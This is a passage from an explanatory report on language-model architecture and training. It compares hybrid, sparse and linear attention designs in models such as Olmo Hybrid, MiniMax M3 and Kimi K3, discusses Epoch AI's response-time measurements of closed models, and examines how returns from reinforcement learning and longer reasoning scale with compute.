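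The hybrid reached the same loss as Olmo 3 with 35 percent fewer tokens, a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.5, and matched it on MMLU with 49 percent fewer, a gain of about 2. After the first stage of training, the hybrid scored higher on mathematics (27.0 to 23.3) but lower on code (17.1 to 19.6). After a further stage on selected data, it was slightly ahead on both. The team kept most settings the same, though the shapes of the two models and a few training details differ. Olmo 3 already saved compute by using sliding-window attention in most layers, so the result shows that Gated DeltaNet worked better alongside full attention than a sliding window did. It doesn't show how either model compares with one that has full attention in every layer.

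Merrill and colleagues also fitted scaling laws to smaller models and traced the hybrid's advantage to the coefficient of the data term, B in the Chinchilla formula. Lowering B without changing the exponent saves the same fraction of tokens at every size. With the Chinchilla exponent of 0.28, an 11 percent lower B saves about 35 percent of the tokens. On this evidence, the hybrid's scaling line is lower than the transformer's but no steeper.

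*Every Attention Matters* (2025) fitted curves of loss against compute for models with different shares of linear attention. Hybrids, which mix linear and full attention, had lower loss than full attention alone across the whole range. A design with seven linear layers for each full-attention layer did well at high compute, so the best mix may depend on scale. The developers chose that ratio for their larger model and four to one for their smaller one. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026), however, found nearly the same loss curve for all its hybrids as for full attention. It predicted the losses of models with 480 million parameters from smaller ones and checked some of the predictions by training.

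The two findings differ less than they seem to. Under the Chinchilla formula, a 35 percent saving in tokens at 100 billion tokens corresponds to a difference of only about 0.04 in loss, which is easy to miss in a plot that covers a wide range. The hybrids also used different low-compute layers, and a gain with Gated DeltaNet might not appear with a sliding window. None of these results is good evidence that hybrids have a steeper scaling slope than full attention.

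The differences are clearer on long texts, where average loss is a poor guide. In *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, the designs differed widely on a measure of long-text prediction after little training, but the gaps shrank as training continued. Developers who judged a hybrid after a short training run could therefore reject it for a weakness that more training would mostly remove. On RULER, a test of finding and using information in long texts, Olmo Hybrid scored 85.0 at 64,000 tokens and Olmo 3 scored 70.9. But the two models used different methods of adapting to long texts. With Olmo 3's method, Olmo Hybrid scored 76.9, so the architecture alone accounted for only about 6 of the 14 points. At 4,000 tokens, Olmo 3 was about 3 points ahead.

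A hybrid can be the better choice even if its loss is no lower, because it costs less to run. Merrill and colleagues calculate that after 32,000 tokens, an efficient form of full attention stores 128 mebibytes per layer, compared with 16 for a sliding-window layer and about 1 for a Gated DeltaNet layer. *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (2026) compared models with 376 million to 3 billion parameters and found that the hybrids' advantages in speed and memory grew with both model size and text length. For a developer whose models process long documents, these savings may matter more than a difference of a few hundredths in loss.

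Removing full attention altogether is riskier. Merrill and colleagues cite evidence that the extra loss of state space models and other purely recurrent designs comes mostly from failing to retrieve information from earlier in the text.

### What proofs can add

Theorists have tried to explain these weaknesses without training any models. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves that for some tasks, a recurrent network or state space model must be exponentially larger than a transformer. The paper won one of two outstanding-paper awards at ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference.

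The task in the proof is to check a written record of a counter. For each whole number n, the counter has about 2^n bits, and a correct record lists every value from all zeros to all ones, one per row. Each cell in a row has an address. To check a cell, the transformer uses attention to find the cell with the same address in the previous row and tests whether the change is allowed. The addresses are only about n bits long, so the transformer's size grows as a modest power of n.

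A recurrent network can't look back, so it has to remember enough about the previous row. The proof turns this into an exact bound:

1. A correct record contains at least 2^(2^n) symbols, because it has to list every value.
2. If a machine with a finite number of memory states accepts any text at all, it accepts one with no more symbols than it has states. In a longer text it would return to an earlier state, and one could cut out everything in between.
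3. A recurrent network that stores D numbers of k bits each has at most 2^(kD) states.
4. So kD must be at least 2^n. For n = 30, the network needs over a billion bits of memory.

The proof assumes an idealized form of attention that selects exactly one token, not the weighted average used in real models. It also doesn't show that training would find the small transformer, and Bergsträßer and colleagues leave that question open. Even for n = 10, the shortest correct record has more than 10^308 symbols, so no real text contains the task. In *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers* (Kamath, Artzi and colleagues, 2026), the award committee praised the paper's conceptual message "notwithstanding critiques".

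Another proof shows an advantage of recurrence. It concerns a program that stores five list positions in five variables, swaps the variables many times, and then looks up the list entry at one of those positions. Merrill and colleagues show that a transformer of fixed depth can't follow an unlimited number of swaps, assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory. A recurrent network can follow the swaps but can't hold an arbitrarily long list. A hybrid of the two can do both, and in small experiments it stayed accurate as the task grew, while the other two got worse.

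The two proofs are compatible because they concern different tasks, and together they give a reason to combine the two kinds of layer. The result on succinctness doesn't count against hybrids, because they keep some attention layers. But neither proof establishes how often such tasks occur in ordinary text, so neither can be used to predict a loss or a slope. Merrill and colleagues argue that a design able to represent more tasks should also learn unrelated ones more efficiently. Their 35 percent reduction in tokens fits that argument, but it could also come from another property of Gated DeltaNet. To test which explanation is right, researchers could train hybrids that differ only in whether their recurrent layers can follow swaps, and compare the losses at several sizes.

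## Developers' reports of changing the architecture in large models

Few controlled comparisons go beyond several billion parameters. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, have changed the attention in much larger models and published the results. Both now use far less full attention than a standard transformer, and their models still perform well. The clearest benefit is that long texts take less computation to process. But a company rarely trains a second full-size model to compare designs, and it wants its product to look good. These reports are therefore better evidence that the new designs work than that the old one would have done worse.

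### MiniMax's return to full attention

MiniMax built its earlier models, MiniMax-Text-01 and M1, as hybrids of linear and full attention. M2, released in October 2025, used full attention in every layer, and users asked why the company had gone backward. MiniMax (2025) answered that the hybrid had at first seemed to be an improvement with no drawbacks, since small hybrids matched full attention on the benchmarks of the time, such as MMLU. At a larger scale, the hybrid was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, which requires connecting several facts to reach an answer.

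The engineers devised quick tests of this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention on them. They still didn't know whether these tests would predict performance at an even larger size, or whether the hybrid had other hidden faults. The post doesn't give scores showing how large the deficit was. But the account is more believable than most company reports because MiniMax was admitting a fault in its own earlier design.

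The hypothetical challenger described earlier did worse than the proven architecture in every small test but better at scale. MiniMax's hybrid did well in small tests but fell short at scale, which is worse because the developer discovers the problem only after paying for a large run. Scaling lines with equal slopes are therefore only limited reassurance, since average loss can hide such a weakness.

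MiniMax's other reason was immature software. In theory, linear attention takes less computation than full attention beyond a few thousand tokens, but many linear designs are so limited by the speed of moving data to and from memory that much of the chip's computing power goes unused. Linear attention was also more sensitive to the low-precision numbers that developers use to save memory. It also needed new ways to support prefix caching, which reuses the computation from earlier parts of a conversation, and speculative decoding, in which a faster predictor drafts tokens for the main model to check. MiniMax thought all these problems were solvable.

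The company also tried a hybrid of full and sliding-window attention. The machine learning writer Raschka gives the results in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*. At 32,000 tokens, both versions scored 99 on two tasks from RULER, the long-text test. At 128,000 tokens, on a task of finding the most common words, full attention scored 90 and the hybrid 72. After fine-tuning, the hybrid did better on two tests of agents, while full attention did better on several others, including the programming test SWE-bench Verified.

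MiniMax had made its sliding-window models by converting a full-attention model and training it further. It concluded that the attention heads that find distant information form early in pretraining and hardly change in later training. Such a head stops working if its layer is converted to read only nearby tokens. The engineers could have kept full attention for those heads, but they saw no way to identify all of them.

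### How M3 chooses what to read

For M3, MiniMax replaced full attention with a sparse form that can still reach any part of the text. Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, describe how it works. The software divides the text into blocks of 128 tokens. For each new token, a layer then does the following:

1. A small scoring step compares the token with every earlier token, using much less computation than full attention.
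2. Each block gets the score of its best-matching token, so one highly relevant word is enough to bring in the whole block.
3. The layer keeps 16 blocks, always including the one that contains the current token.
4. Ordinary attention reads the tokens in those blocks, at most 2,048 of them, and ignores the rest.

The layer's attention heads form four groups, and each group selects its own blocks. In a text of a million tokens, each group attends to about 0.2 percent of them.

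Ordinary training can't teach the scoring step directly, because a block is either selected or not, and a tiny change in its score usually doesn't change which blocks are selected. Lai and colleagues therefore train the scores to match the weights that the main attention gives to the same tokens. The model starts training with full attention everywhere, so that the scoring step can learn from that attention before it begins selecting blocks.

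The scoring step still compares every pair of tokens, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. The figures in the table come from applying the formula in Lai and colleagues' paper to their test model, assuming that the scoring vectors have 128 entries. That value reproduces the 28.4-fold reduction they report for a million tokens.

| Text length (tokens) | Share of the text that one group reads | Reduction in attention computation |
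|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 25% | 1.9 times |
| 32,768 | 6.3% | 6.4 times |
| 131,072 | 1.6% | 16 times |
| 1,048,576 | 0.2% | 28.4 times |

At the longest length, scoring takes almost 90 percent of the remaining attention computation. However long the text gets, the method can't reduce attention computation by more than a factor of 32, so the quadratic part becomes much smaller but remains. The measured gains are smaller than the calculated ones because selecting and collecting blocks takes time. On Nvidia H800 chips with a million tokens, the model processed its prompt 14.2 times as fast as with full attention and generated text 7.6 times as fast.

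Lai and colleagues ran a large controlled comparison, which most developers' reports lack. They trained three versions of a model with 109 billion parameters, about 6 billion of them active, on 3 trillion tokens each. One version used full attention, one used sparse attention almost from the start, and one switched from full to sparse attention after 2.6 trillion tokens.

| Test | Full attention | Sparse from the start | Converted to sparse |
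|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 67.0 | 67.2 | 66.8 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 67.7 | 66.6 | 66.1 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic problems) | 76.2 | 77.7 | 73.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 61.0 | 64.0 | 57.9 |
| RULER, 32,000 tokens | 75.0 | 77.5 | 75.7 |

The loss curves of the first two versions were almost identical. The model with sparse attention from the start beat full attention on 24 of 30 benchmarks, and the converted model did so on 14. These results show that sparse attention causes no large general loss of quality at this size. They don't establish that attending to less text makes a model more capable, because several of the largest gains came on image and video tests, and Lai and colleagues don't estimate how much scores vary between identical runs.

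Long texts are a harder test. After more training on them, the converted model scored 72.1 on RULER at 128,000 tokens, against 72.0 for full attention. On HELMET, a broader set of long-text tasks, it scored 45.9 against 46.5. It was weakest at finding and ranking relevant passages, where it trailed by 2.1 points. On common-word tasks, where the sliding-window hybrid had lost 18 points, this model lost about 1.4. However, these quality tests stop at 128,000 tokens, while the headline speeds are for a million. Lai and colleagues say the remaining gap in long-text retrieval still needs work.

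Sparse attention also avoids some of MiniMax's earlier software problems. It keeps the usual keys and values for every token, so a server can reuse them when a conversation continues, but it therefore doesn't shrink this stored data as linear attention does. Converting a trained model was also easier, probably because every layer can still reach distant text and the attention heads that retrieve it can keep working.

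### Linear attention in a model with 2.8 trillion parameters

Moonshot AI kept linear attention and improved it. Its version, Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), stores the preceding text in a table of numbers, and the model uses a key to look up a value in it. Simple linear attention adds each new value to what the table already returns for the key. If the table returns 3 and the new value is 5, the next lookup returns 8. KDA looks up the old value first and adds only the difference, so at full strength the next lookup returns 5. Gated DeltaNet, the linear attention in Olmo Hybrid, also does this, and it lets old entries fade at one rate for each attention head. In KDA, each row of the table fades at its own rate, so the model can keep some kinds of information longer than others.

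Moonshot tried the design in 2025 in Kimi Linear, a model with 48 billion parameters, and reported that it outperformed a full-attention version trained with the same recipe. *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos*, an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis (Chen, Choudhari and colleagues, 2026), reports that three KDA layers for each full-attention layer gave the best balance of quality and efficiency. Kimi K3 followed in July 2026 with almost 60 times as many parameters. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, calls it essentially a scaled-up production version of Kimi Linear. K3 has 69 KDA layers and 24 full-attention layers.

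*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), from another developer, compared KDA with Gated DeltaNet in models with 5 to 15 billion parameters. KDA lowered the loss by about 0.02 and raised scores in mathematics by 2 to 6 points. By the original Chinchilla formula, lowering the loss of a Chinchilla-sized model by 0.02 would take about 1.8 times the compute. The factor would be smaller for these models, since loss falls faster at small scale. The developers had no stake in KDA's reputation, so their result is better support for it than a second report from Moonshot would be. But both methods are kinds of linear attention, so the result doesn't show that either is better than full attention.

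Moonshot also had to solve the caching problem that MiniMax had described. In full attention, a server can reuse the stored keys and values up to any point in a text. KDA overwrites its table as it processes text, so the server can return to an earlier point only if it saved a copy of the table there. Saving a copy after every token would make memory use grow with the text, which KDA is meant to avoid. The serving software vLLM saves a copy every 32,000 tokens and at the end of each prompt. Memory use is therefore lower than with full attention, but it isn't the constant amount that the theory of linear attention suggests.

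Caching matters because programming agents reread long histories. In the recorded Claude Code sessions that SemiAnalysis uses for its speed tests, the median turn had 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens, and the median session had 65 turns. Kimi (2026) reported that its servers found the needed text in the cache more than 90 percent of the time in coding work. If that is accurate, Moonshot largely overcame one of MiniMax's main objections within nine months.

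One of Moonshot's leading researchers said that the company kept full attention in a quarter of the layers because it hadn't found anything better yet and didn't want to make too many changes at once. The second reason is the argument for a proven architecture, applied to one part of the network. Chen and colleagues guessed in August 2026 that a later model would replace these layers. K3.1 Pro did so in November, as Raschka describes. It keeps the 69 KDA layers, but the other 24 now use DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which selects up to 2,048 individual tokens. Epoch AI lists two other models with a similar combination, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and GLM-5.3-Flash.

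### Where the 2.5-fold gain comes from

In the abstract of its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot reports an improvement of about 2.5 times "in overall scaling efficiency over Kimi K2". This most naturally means a compute-equivalent gain of about 2.5, but Moonshot doesn't specify in the abstract whether it measured the gain by loss or by a benchmark score, or at what model size.

The 2.5 figure also reflects much more than the new attention. The abstract attributes the gain to KDA, Attention Residuals, a new mixture-of-experts design, and "refined training and data recipes" together. K2 was already an advanced model, which *Kimi K2* (2025) describes as a mixture-of-experts transformer with a trillion parameters, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens with the efficient Muon optimizer. K3 doubled the number of experts used per token from 8 to 16, chosen from 896, and used a modified version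 of Muon. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* likewise attributes part of the 2.5 to training.

Chen and colleagues at Moonshot separately report that Attention Residuals improve compute efficiency by a factor of 1.25. If separate gains multiply, all the other changes together contributed a factor of 2, and Attention Residuals account for about a quarter of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. But gains often overlap, as they did in the MIT experiments with older refinements. The overall factor of 2.5 isn't enough to determine how much of the gain came from architecture as a whole, and a developer who adopted only KDA should expect a much smaller gain.

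K3's benchmark scores also can't show whether it would have done worse with full attention. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that K3 scored 57 on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Claude Fable 5 scored 60, GPT-5.6 Sol 59, and the next open model, GLM-5.2, 51. A model with linear attention in three-quarters of its layers can therefore come close to the best closed models of its time. To compare the two designs, Moonshot would have to train the same model with full attention, at enormous expense.

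### Why Attention Residuals might work for Moonshot and fail elsewhere

Every layer of a standard transformer adds its output to the running vector with the same weight, so after 90 layers any early output makes up only a small part of the vector. With Attention Residuals, each layer compares a learned query with the earlier outputs and takes a weighted average of them, as attention does with tokens. To limit communication between chips, K3 groups its 93 layers into eight blocks, and each layer takes its weighted average over the summed outputs of earlier blocks. Raschka puts the overhead at about 4 percent in training and 2 percent in use, which is worthwhile if the 1.25 holds at K3's size.

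But the same idea was among the worst failures in the Tencent test by Zhao and colleagues, with a loss 13 percent above the baseline's. Depth can explain part of the difference, because a model with 28 layers, like the larger one at Tencent, has less dilution to fix than one with 93. Depth doesn't explain why the loss rose so much, though, since fixing a minor problem should have little effect.

*Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) offers a more specific explanation. In its tests, the weights in the deep layers became too even, and the largest weight fell to about 0.2. Those layers then received a blend of many earlier outputs and lost most of their ability to select among them. The original method did slightly worse than an ordinary transformer, with a perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) of 32.38 compared with 32.22. A modified version kept its largest weights near 0.6 and reached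 31.45. The researchers were proposing the modified version, so they had an interest in finding fault with the original.

The original method also fell behind in a test with 8 billion parameters, but that run lasted only 10,000 steps, or about 1.3 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of the amount recommended under the Chinchilla ratio. Chen and colleagues note that in Moonshot's tests the advantage of Attention Residuals grew late in training, when the learning rate falls. A layer has to learn what to retrieve from earlier layers, and a very short run may end before it does.

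None of this fully explains the Tencent result. The difference between 32.38 and 32.22 is only 0.005 in loss, and a 13 percent difference is dozens of times as large. A gap that large suggests the implementation or the training settings were wrong for the method. Zhao and colleagues used one recipe for every variant, while Moonshot developed the method and its recipe together. The most informative next test would be training Moonshot's block version and the Tencent version side by side, at the same depth and with separately tuned learning rates. Until someone does that, K3 is good evidence that Attention Residuals can work in a very deep model but weak evidence that they would help an ordinary one.

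### Timing the closed models

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the architectures of their leading models, but outsiders can measure how quickly the models respond. The computation for full attention grows with the square of the prompt's length. If it takes up much of the wait for the first word, doubling the length of a long prompt should more than double that wait.

In 2026, Epoch AI sent prompts of about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens to two GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Sol, and to Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. The researchers turned reasoning off and asked for a single word, so nearly all the work was reading. A number that changed with every request kept the servers from reusing earlier computation beyond a short opening. The researchers mixed long and short prompts at random, in case the servers were busier at some times than at others. They then fitted

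time = α + βx + γx²

where x is the prompt's length in millions of tokens and the time is in seconds. The γ term measures the curvature. The 95% intervals come from a similar fit, repeated on resampled data.

| Model | Requests | β | γ | 95% interval for γ | Fitted time at 100,000 tokens | Fitted time at 850,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72 | 5.5 | 8.0 | 6.8 to 9.1 | 1.3 s | 11.2 s |
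| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30 | 11.6 | 10.4 | 9.0 to 13.0 | 1.9 s | 18.0 s |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 112 | 13.1 | −0.2 | −1.2 to 1.3 | 1.8 s | 11.5 s |
| Claude Opus 5 | 48 | 20.4 | 1.6 | −6.3 to 9.7 | 3.8 s | 20.2 s |

For both GPT models, time clearly curves upward as the number of tokens grows. At 850,000 tokens, the quadratic term accounts for about half of Terra's time. Even at the top of Sonnet's interval, the quadratic term would account for less than a tenth of the time at 900,000 tokens. The data for Opus are much noisier, and its interval includes Terra's curvature, so Opus can't be counted with Sonnet as a clear case of low curvature.

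Despite its strong curve, Terra answered slightly faster than Sonnet even at 850,000 tokens. The curvature would matter more for longer texts. If the fitted curves continued to 10 million tokens, more than any of these models accepts, each further 10,000 tokens would add about 1.7 seconds for Terra and 0.13 seconds for Sonnet.

Epoch AI concludes that full attention adds much less to response times for long prompts in Claude than in GPT. This is the most likely explanation for Sonnet's results, but the design can't be identified from response times alone. Linear attention, sliding windows and sparse attention could all give a nearly straight line over this range of prompt lengths. For example, the computation in M3's scoring step grows with the square of the text's length, but it is only a thirty-second of what full attention takes. Response times also depend on how a company runs its servers.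 If a company gave long prompts more chips, its response times would curve less without any change to the model.

A curve also doesn't mean that the GPT models use full attention in every layer. Terra's quadratic and linear times are equal at about 690,000 tokens. By Kaplan and colleagues' count, a standard transformer reaches that point at about twelve tokens per vector entry. If Terra used full attention throughout, its vectors would therefore have some 57,000 entries, eight times as many as Kimi K2's. A mixture of experts has different proportions, and chips don't do both kinds of work equally fast, but the difference is large. OpenAI may well use attention that takes less computation in some layers too, as it did with sliding windows in its open model gpt-oss.

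In later measurements, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol still had strong curvature, with γ values of 11.6 and 11.7, but Sol's successor, GPT-6.1 Sol, had a γ of only 4.8. GPT-6.1 Sol took one second longer than GPT-6 Sol on 50,000 tokens and two seconds less on 850,000. OpenAI could have changed the model, the servers or both.

Prices and products are consistent with the measurements. When Epoch AI ran its tests, OpenAI charged twice as much for input to GPT-5.6 when a prompt exceeded 272,000 tokens, while Anthropic's rate didn't change with length. By default, OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, condenses its history before reaching that length, while Anthropic's Claude Code lets the latest models keep up to a million tokens. A company can therefore limit the computation attention requires by shortening what the model reads, without changing the architecture. Prices also reflect commercial strategy,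 so they are weak evidence about design.

### Amended transformers

M2, M3, K3 and K3.1 Pro are all transformers as most people use the word, though only M2 meets the stricter definition that requires full attention in every layer. All four are stacks of layers that alternate between moving information from token to token and processing each token by itself. They all learn to predict the next token and use large matrix multiplications that suit today's chips.

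| Model | How tokens exchange information | Access to individual earlier tokens |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2 | Full attention in all 62 layers | Every token, in every layer |
| MiniMax M3 | Sparse attention | Tokens in the selected blocks |
| Kimi K3 | Linear attention in 69 layers, full attention in 24 | Every token, in 24 layers |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Linear attention in 69 layers, sparse attention in 24 | Up to 2,048 selected tokens at a time, in 24 layers |

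A design's name is a less useful test of how far it departs from the transformer than whether a developer can convert a trained transformer into it. Lai and colleagues switched to sparse attention with only 13 percent of the training left, and the model kept most of its abilities. M3's design is an amendment to the transformer because most of what a transformer has learned remains useful in it. K3 departs further because, besides using linear layers, it changes how layers pass information upward and has no separate signal for each token's position. It is the strongest evidence so far that developers can replace several standard parts at once in a very large model.

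Even so, both companies made the change in steps. Moonshot tested KDA in a model a sixtieth the size of K3 and put off replacing full attention until the next release. MiniMax returned to full attention when its hybrid disappointed, then tested the sparse design against it in a 109-billion-parameter model. Their main motive was cost. MiniMax argues in its post that the purpose of efficient attention is to save compute, so a developer who wants the same quality from fewer training tokens should try something else. These changes therefore show that running the transformer on long texts has become expensive enough to justify the risk of changing it. They are not evidence that it has stopped improving with size.

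## Experiments on reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Since late 2024, developers have put a growing share of their compute into two things besides pretraining. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by rewarding it for good answers. Longer reasoning means that the finished model writes out more intermediate steps before it answers. A typical step of RL on problems with checkable answers works like this:

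1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, often 16, each with its own reasoning.
2. A program checks them, for example against a known solution, and gives each right answer +1 and each wrong one −1.
3. The program subtracts the group's average. If 4 of 16 answers are right, the average is −0.5, so a right answer scores 1.5 above it and a wrong one 0.5 below.
4. Training makes the tokens in above-average answers more likely and those in below-average answers less likely.

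GRPO, a widely used RL method from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, compares each of the model's answers to a problem with the average for the group. If all the answers in a group of 16 are right, or all are wrong, none differs from the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. RL therefore needs a pretrained model that already succeeds some of the time.

Neither method requires a new architecture. RL adjusts the same parameters as pretraining, using a different signal, and longer reasoning runs the same network for more tokens. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), for example, describes a reasoning model built on a mixture-of-experts transformer with five sliding-window layers for each full-attention layer. During RL, Microsoft raised the limit on answer length from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens without changing that design. But longer reasoning increases the compute that full attention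 needs, which strengthens the case for the more efficient kinds of attention that MiniMax and Moonshot adopted.

### A curve with a ceiling

The largest public study of returns to RL is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. It used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. The team trained it on a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems and kept 1,000 of them aside. After every 100 training steps, the model attempted each of those 1,000 problems 16 times, and the researchers fitted this curve to its average success rate:

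R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

Here R is the success rate after C GPU-hours, and R0 is the starting rate. A is the ceiling that the success rate would approach with unlimited compute. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how sharply the curve rises around that point. The curve is S-shaped when compute is plotted on a logarithmic axis.

In an invented example, a model starts at 20 percent, has a ceiling of 60 percent and reaches the midpoint between them after 1,000 GPU-hours, with B equal to 1. The last column extends the straight line through the first three points.

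| GPU-hours | Success rate on the S-curve | Success rate on a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.6% | 23.6% |
| 1,000 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 10,000 | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| 100,000 | 59.6% | 72.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 60.0% | 89.1% |

Each tenfold increase in GPU-hours adds 16.4 points up to 10,000 GPU-hours, and these three results show no sign of a ceiling. The next tenfold increase, to 100,000 GPU-hours, adds 3.2 points.

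Khatri and colleagues also tried a power law and found it unreliable. When they fitted it to one run between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, it predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem. When they started the fit at 5,000 hours, it predicted a ceiling of 74 percent. The S-curve predicted a ceiling of 64.5 percent both times, and the run leveled off near 65 percent.

Pretraining curves also have a limit, the irreducible loss, but no model could do better than that. A model at the ceiling of this RL run would still fail more than a third of the problems, so for that run the ceiling is a real usefulness wall. Developers can raise the ceiling, though, because it depends on the model and the training recipe. A plateau in one RL run is therefore stronger evidence against that run's setup than against RL in general.

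### What moves the ceiling and what only saves time

Some changes raised the ceiling in Khatri and colleagues' experiments. The software that generates answers and the software that trains on them compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, and RL is very sensitive to this mismatch. More precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 percent. A different loss function also raised it considerably. Larger batches and a longer limit on reasoning slowed early training but raised the ceiling, so a team that stopped early would have rejected both, just as a team that relies on small tests can reject an architecture that would do better at scale.

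A larger pretrained model helped a great deal. Llama 4 Scout, a mixture of experts with 17 billion active parameters, passed the 8-billion-parameter model's best result with a sixth of the RL compute the smaller model had used, and its fitted performance ceiling was much higher.

Other choices mainly affected speed, including how to average the loss over answers, how to rescale the rewards, and whether the generating and training chips work continuously instead of waiting for each other. But a choice that raises the ceiling in one setup may affect only speed in another. When the team combined its best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and then undid them one at a time, most versions reached about the same ceiling and differed in speed. Even the precision fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model in this test, although it still helped Scout. Several of these changes seem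 to repair the same instability, so a developer who has already fixed it one way gains less from the next change.

The forecasts were accurate over a short range. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a 100,000-hour run closely predicted the rest, and for Scout, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 hours predicted results up to 45,000. Small runs helped the team choose the recipe, but the team predicted each large run from its own early results, whereas OpenAI forecast GPT-4's performance from separate, much smaller models. The forecasts were also tested on 1,000 problems from the same collection as the training problems. With small batches, the model kept improving on these problems while its scores on outside benchmarks stagnated.

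*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the S-curve against a straight line on two runs of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Both shapes fitted the first 200 training steps almost equally well, so a developer can't tell from a straight stretch like this how far away the ceiling is. When the researchers continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute, the run trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code began to level off as the S-curve predicted. Forecasts for coding and planning tests were less reliable than those for mathematics.

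The choice of score also matters. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained small networks at Google DeepMind to play two video games. Average reward was a poor basis for extrapolation because the points a game awards don't rise evenly with learning. The researchers instead compared players by how often one outscored the other on the same level, and converted the results into Elo ratings, as in chess. Ratings rose by 224 points in one game and 241 in the other for every tenfold increase in compute, and the trend held for up to a hundred times the compute used in the fit. On the usual Elo scale, a player with ten times the compute would win about four times in five. Elo has no maximum, so it can keep rising where a success rate has to flatten. But Zheng and colleagues also found a range of compute over which the best model size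 shrank as compute grew, and they doubt that every RL task has a scaling law.

### Ord's exchange rate

Toby Ord, who had called the returns in the original scaling laws poor, argues that the returns from RL are worse. His *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) compares two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Both show scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Using about 100 times as much compute for reasoning raised the score from about 20 to 80 percent, while the same increase in compute for RL raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent.

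The RL line is about half as steep as the line for longer reasoning, so the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases. At these rates, going from 20 to 80 percent takes 100 times the reasoning or 10,000 times the RL. A chart for the later model o3 is roughly consistent with this, showing a rise from 26 to 88 percent over a 10,000-fold increase. Calculating from these rounded readings gives factors of about 4,300 and 7,400, so the 10,000 figure is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

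Ord then estimated how much RL it would take to match the gain from a full GPT generation, such as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, for which OpenAI increased pretraining compute about a hundredfold. Other researchers had estimated that a model needs about 1,000 times as much reasoning to match that gain. Ord again doubled the number of tenfold increases, from three to six, which gives 1,000,000 times as much RL.

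At first, developers could scale up RL with little effect on total training compute, because they were using so little RL. If RL uses 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining compute. Once RL uses as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times the pretraining compute, which is a 5.5-fold increase. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached that point by July 2025. Ord concluded that the period when developers could scale up RL with little extra compute was almost over, and that further gains would have to come from longer reasoning, which costs money every time someone uses the model.

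Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that longer reasoning often improves performance more than extra RL does for the same compute, but disputes both Ord's factor of 10,000 and his claim that the inference cost will last. The charts have few points, and OpenAI had removed the numbers from their compute axes. Better training methods can also make performance rise faster with compute. In Khatri and colleagues' comparison, ScaleRL improved more than twice as fast as GRPO. Doubling the slope would cut Ord's factor from 10,000 to 100, so his estimate depends heavily on the training method. However, that comparison used much less compute than o1 or o3, and a steeper slope doesn't help once a model nears its performance ceiling.

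Epoch AI estimates that the price of reaching a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Scoring about 27 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. GPT-5.2 had a higher price per token, so the cost fell only about threefold. If prices keep falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, then in two to three years a task that needs a hundred times as much reasoning as another would cost what the other costs now. This helps people who can wait, but the newest abilities would remain expensive when they first appear.

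Part of the growing cost may not reflect diminishing returns. The forum post *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that bigger tasks take more work from people too. If an eight-hour task needs eight times as many tokens as a one-hour task, the model's cost relative to a human's hasn't changed. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, has some supporting data from 289 software and cybersecurity tasks. The longer a task takes a person, the more tokens it tended to need, even from whichever tested model solved it with the fewest, though there was a lot of variation.

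### When more reasoning stops helping

In *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), Zhou, Ling and colleagues measured the accuracy of two open models, R1-32B and s1-32B, with 32 billion parameters each, at reasoning lengths from 500 to 16,000 tokens. If a model tried to stop early, the software added the word "Wait" to keep it reasoning. When the model reached the token limit, the software made it answer. The researchers tested the models on 60 AIME problems and 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond.

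| Reasoning tokens | R1-32B on AIME | s1-32B on AIME | R1-32B on GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 37.8% | 33.2% | 41.4% |
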